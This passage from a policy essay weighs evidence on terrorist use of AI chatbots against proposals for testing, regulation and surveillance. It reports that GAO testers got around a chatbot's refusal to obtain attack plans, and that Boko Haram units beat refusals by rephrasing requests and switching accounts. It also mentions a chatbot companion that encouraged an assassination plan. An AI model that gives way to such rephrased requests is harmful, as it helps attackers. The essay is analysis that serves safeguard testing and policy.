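In July 2026 an amendment delayed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the new dates are December 2027 and August 2028. The high-risk group includes some police tools, such as certain systems that assess how likely a person is to commit a crime, but not ordinary chatbots. The delay therefore affects Weimann's proposal for predicting attacks more than it affects chatbot safety, since police in the EU can use such tools for longer before the extra checks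 apply. The Act already bans crime predictions based only on profiling or personality traits. It exempts national security, so an intelligence agency could use a prediction tool without following any of these rules.

### Regulation in the US and the UK

Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of their red-teaming. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Some testing continues by agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with government institutes in the US and the UK. Weimann favours this sort of public-private cooperation, but a company can withdraw from it.

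The only American measure specifically about terrorist misuse of AI is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would not regulate companies. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to send Congress a yearly report on terrorists' use of generative AI, publish a version of it, and share information with state and local intelligence centres. The bill also includes a clause on protecting privacy and civil liberties. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), the official report on the bill, includes an estimate that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years.

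The bill fits Weimann's first goal, better understanding, but hardly addresses the other two. Each report would have to analyse incidents involving propaganda and recruitment, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Oddly, the bill does not list help with ordinary attacks, although the department could choose to cover it.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on 19 November 2025. LegiScan's tracking page, *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), shows it waiting in the Senate's homeland security committee, along with a related Senate bill from June 2026. Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

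The same committee may soon return to the subject. In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced plans for a terrorist attack in the US in under 12 hours, Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. One chatbot at first refused to give details about explosives, but the investigators got around the refusal.

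The GAO's test has an advantage over Weimann's because investigators checked the answers by consulting experts and visiting sites. They found some mistakes, including roads in the wrong place. The press account mentions no comparison with a web search, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots added. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request, but said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation and will chair the committee from January, plans early hearings on AI risks.

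A broader Senate draft would let the government block some releases and require developers to design against catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Ted Cruz, one of its negotiators, has said the work concerns biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover ordinary attacks either. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

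Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has been more cautious about new terrorism laws. He discussed generative AI at length in his annual report of July 2025. He accepts that AI-made falsehoods could feed hostility and eventually violence, but Computer Weekly quotes him as seeing "no role for terrorism legislation here" because the link would be too indirect. Treating divisive falsehoods as terrorism could also threaten free speech, since the law could then cover a great deal of ordinary political abuse. Weimann's team had its highest success rate with polarising content, which Hall's view suggests is the category in the test least suited to counterterrorism law.

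Hall suggested that the government consider a narrower offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The offence would cover someone who built a chatbot for that purpose, but not the maker of a general chatbot that somebody misused. It is unclear whether the government has taken up the idea.

GIFCT's working group warns that these differences between countries let terrorists look for "safe havens" where the rules are loose. Saltman and Gilmour reviewed 13 sets of AI rules and principles from around the world and classed 11 as voluntary. The exceptions were the EU's AI Act and a set of Chinese measures. A large market can still set rules for companies elsewhere, since the AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. Shared industry standards, which GIFCT hopes to encourage, can also fill some of the gaps without a treaty.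 Both approaches depend on companies wanting European customers or a good reputation, so a developer that wants neither could still release an open-weight model.

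## Is terrorist use of AI serious enough to justify the proposals?

Weimann's test showed that chatbots would often answer a terrorist's questions, but not that the answers make an attack more likely or more deadly. To justify his proposals, he needs evidence that terrorists gain something from AI.

In the 2024 article, Weimann and colleagues write that language models could let terrorists learn, plan and spread their message "with greater efficiency, accuracy, and impact than ever before". Groups could produce propaganda faster and spread it through automated accounts. Chatbots could talk to possible recruits and tailor the message to each person's beliefs. AI could also help with cyberattacks and drones. The test's categories add disinformation and attack planning to these predictions of what terrorists might do.

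### The sceptical case

Three security researchers at Coventry University argued in CTC Sentinel in May 2026 that people often overstate the risk. They accept that terrorists use generative AI and will use it more, but doubt that it lets terrorists do much they could not do before.

Their argument uses the idea of an affordance, a psychologist's term for what something lets a person or animal do. A tree can be a hiding place, a source of food or a lookout, depending on who needs what. Users may likewise find a purpose for a tool that its maker never intended. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found one for a cheap timer sold to remind motorists about parking meters. Users can also believe a tool helps when it doesn't, as they might with a chatbot that gives confident but wrong answers about chemistry. So one has to know what terrorists need and what they can already get elsewhere, as well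 as what a chatbot can produce.

The researchers expect chatbots to save terrorists time in planning attacks, mainly by speeding up the online research on targets they have done for years, rather than give them new abilities. The researchers found many scenarios involving new weapons, but little evidence that terrorists could get from a chatbot's answer to a previously unknown method. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious capability, because such weapons are hard to make and use.

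They are just as doubtful about propaganda and recruitment. People filter what they read through their existing beliefs and their friends, and ignore most of it. Everyone else can now produce endless content too, so terrorists must compete harder for attention. A religious movement may also lose authority if its followers learn that a machine wrote its material.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that extremists make limited use of AI for propaganda. GNET reports that supporters of the Islamic State, rather than its official accounts, have made most of the AI material in its name. The far right uses AI more, but it featured in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on extremism, Baele calls such use "sporadic and disjointed", but he also points out that AI removes the main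 limits on making propaganda, which are time, money and skilled staff.

Disinformation may be a bigger worry. CSIS expects it to be most dangerous just after an attack, when facts are scarce and rumours spread quickly. A fake video doesn't have to convince many people then, because confusion may be enough to start a riot or provoke a government into overreacting.

The Coventry researchers also note that Western leaders warned first of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of terrorist cyberattacks, while actual terrorists were using knives and vehicles. They say nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They argue that exaggerated fears take money and attention from other counterterrorism work and can lead governments into bad decisions, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

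CSIS reached a similar view in July 2026. In its brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe most terrorist groups as cautious and say they prefer reliable methods, because a failed experiment can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers. Their brief quotes the CTC Sentinel article, so it isn't wholly independent support. They also caution that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

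Broader assessments of the threat show no sudden change either. In its annual terrorism report, *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency Europol counted 45 attacks in the EU in 2025 and said that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025, and found that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed. Figures this broad could easily hide a small effect from AI, though, because the total would look much the same if AI had helped with two or three of the 45 attacks.

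The weak point of the sceptical case is that it relies on missing evidence. Security agencies often don't release details of how suspects used AI, and few researchers can ask members of armed groups about it. The CTC Sentinel article cites a terrorism scholar who observed that jihadis did not seem to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. A study published two months later contradicted that observation.

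### What former Boko Haram members say

The study, by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria with two rival factions. One of them, Islamic State West Africa Province, is aligned with the Islamic State. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in the north-east of the country. ADF Magazine describes the former members as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), an article for the website Lawfare, Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. She says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had by then worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

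The fullest press account is HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said that both factions used AI before, during and after operations, for weapons problems, tactics, security and reviews of what went wrong. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session reportedly had 30 to 50 people. Each faction then set up a unit to question the chatbots, pass on the answers and manage accounts and paid subscriptions.

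Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They sent questions to the unit or to a commander, who sent back answers. This undermines one of the sceptics' smaller points, that low internet use in places such as Chad limits what terrorists there can do with AI, because a group organised like this needs only a few people online.

It is harder to say whether the AI's help mattered. Former members credited it with more powerful explosives and better coordinated attacks. But Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her evidence is testimony, which former members may have exaggerated or misremembered. The experienced foreign jihadists who taught commanders to use a chatbot could presumably have taught them other skills too, and an interviewee might not know which training had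 led to any improvement.

One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it then learned from AI to send smaller units. The group might have drawn that conclusion from the losses alone. Following AI's advice also sometimes went badly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training while trying to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film with AI's help, and eight succeeded.

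Even with these doubts, the study is the strongest evidence for Weimann's position. It shows that an organised group kept using the tools when it had reason to drop them if they were useless, and evidence from 27 people is harder to dismiss than one suspect's chat history. Boko Haram is also the kind of active, capable group in which, on CSIS's reasoning, a small improvement could lead to many deaths.

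The study is less conclusive about safeguards. Chatbots refused some requests, and trained users rephrased them, asked the foreign trainers for help or changed accounts. Juelich writes that users got around "some safeguards", but she did not test whether these tactics work on newer models.

### Plots and attacks by individuals

Individual cases are better documented, but the evidence rarely shows whether AI provided uplift. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, which is separate from Weimann's institute, the ICT, reviewed such cases in October 2026. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. An earlier count, Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots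 and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), also reported a marked rise.

Terrorists could use AI more often without doing more harm. Chatbots are so common that some plotters would use them even if they made no difference, much as plotters use online maps. ICCT also chose its cases because they involved AI. To learn whether AI makes plots more dangerous, researchers would have to compare these cases with similar plots in which nobody used it.

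CSIS describes the charge sheet in the Delhi case below, and ICCT describes the arrest in Montreal. The Finnish case comes from *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, and Baele discusses the Windsor Castle case.

| Case | Alleged or reported role of AI | What is established | Did the help matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | Investigators say the main accused learned about bomb-making from ChatGPT and YouTube | The bombing took place, but a charge sheet is an accusation, not a verdict | Unclear, since he allegedly used both |
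| Suspected school plot, Montreal, August 2026 | Police allege that a teenager used AI in possible planning | Only the arrest | Unknown, as the details are not public |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | The 16-year-old attacker wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help | The stabbing took place, and the press reports the use of ChatGPT as fact | Perhaps to the manifesto, but there is no sign that it helped with the violence |
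| Plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, Windsor Castle, December 2021 | The man discussed his plan with a chatbot companion | A court convicted him, and the conversations are well documented | Possibly as encouragement rather than as instruction |

Press reports don't always make these distinctions. In *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, McElroy (2026) presents ChatGPT's role in the Delhi bombing as an established fact, though a charge sheet can only allege it.

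The Windsor Castle case suggests that a chatbot can do harm by encouraging a lonely person's plan, which a search engine wouldn't do even if it supplied the same facts. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism also argues that finding a bomb-making manual is very different from having a "bomb-making coach". Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, accepts that chatbots now do some of what human planners abroad used to do for lone attackers, but he doubts that AI alone will make attacks more successful or much more common. The two views are compatible, because a chatbot can help someone start preparing an attack without making them competent to carry it out.

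### Which proposals hold up?

The more burdensome a proposal is, the more evidence it needs. A measure is justified if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes. Nobody can yet say how much AI adds to the harm terrorists cause, but a measure that imposes little burden can be justified even if AI adds only a little.

Testing doesn't take much work, since a small team that included several students and interns ran Weimann's experiment in four weeks. Tracking how terrorists use AI would probably cost little, judging by the estimate for the American bill on yearly reports. Both make sense even if the sceptics are right, because they would show if that changed. The same goes for most of the cooperation Weimann wants between companies, researchers and security agencies.

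If Juelich's account is right, the tests of AI safeguards need to change. Weimann's team and Tech Against Terrorism both relied on single questions, but the Boko Haram units shared methods, tried again after a refusal and moved between accounts. Juelich wants companies to run tests against groups that behave like this. Companies could also look for linked accounts, although a group with its own laptops and outside trainers might then switch to an open-weight model.

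Burdensome regulation is harder to justify on present evidence. A law that made companies refuse far more questions about weapons or extremism would affect novelists, students and researchers every day, and its benefit is still unknown. There is a better case for narrow duties, such as testing powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents, which the EU already requires.

Wide surveillance has the weakest case. It raises privacy objections and would produce false alarms whichever side is right about uplift. Juelich's findings do little to support it, because they concern a few trained people in a known armed group, and screening millions of ordinary users would be a poor way to find them. Lone attackers are a better argument for it, but a narrower measure might do more, such as requiring AI companies to report credible threats they find on their own services. British Columbia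 plans to sue OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who committed a school shooting in February 2026. Baele expects AI to strengthen both extremists and powerful states, which is another reason to be careful about what states may do with it.

Supporters of stronger measures can reply that waiting for proof means acting only after people have died. This argument is most convincing for the rarest and worst attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack. Governments can't wait for several such attacks before deciding, so they have to rely on tests and expert judgement. CSIS, despite its caution, wants rigorous testing and independent audits for chemical and biological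 risks.

The reply is weaker for ordinary attacks, which are common enough for investigators to learn from. If a rule turns out to be necessary, it can follow within a year or two. But the evidence can also arrive late. Foreign jihadists were training Boko Haram commanders to use AI in 2023, the year of Weimann's test, but Juelich's report did not appear until July 2026, when ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* and other outlets covered it.
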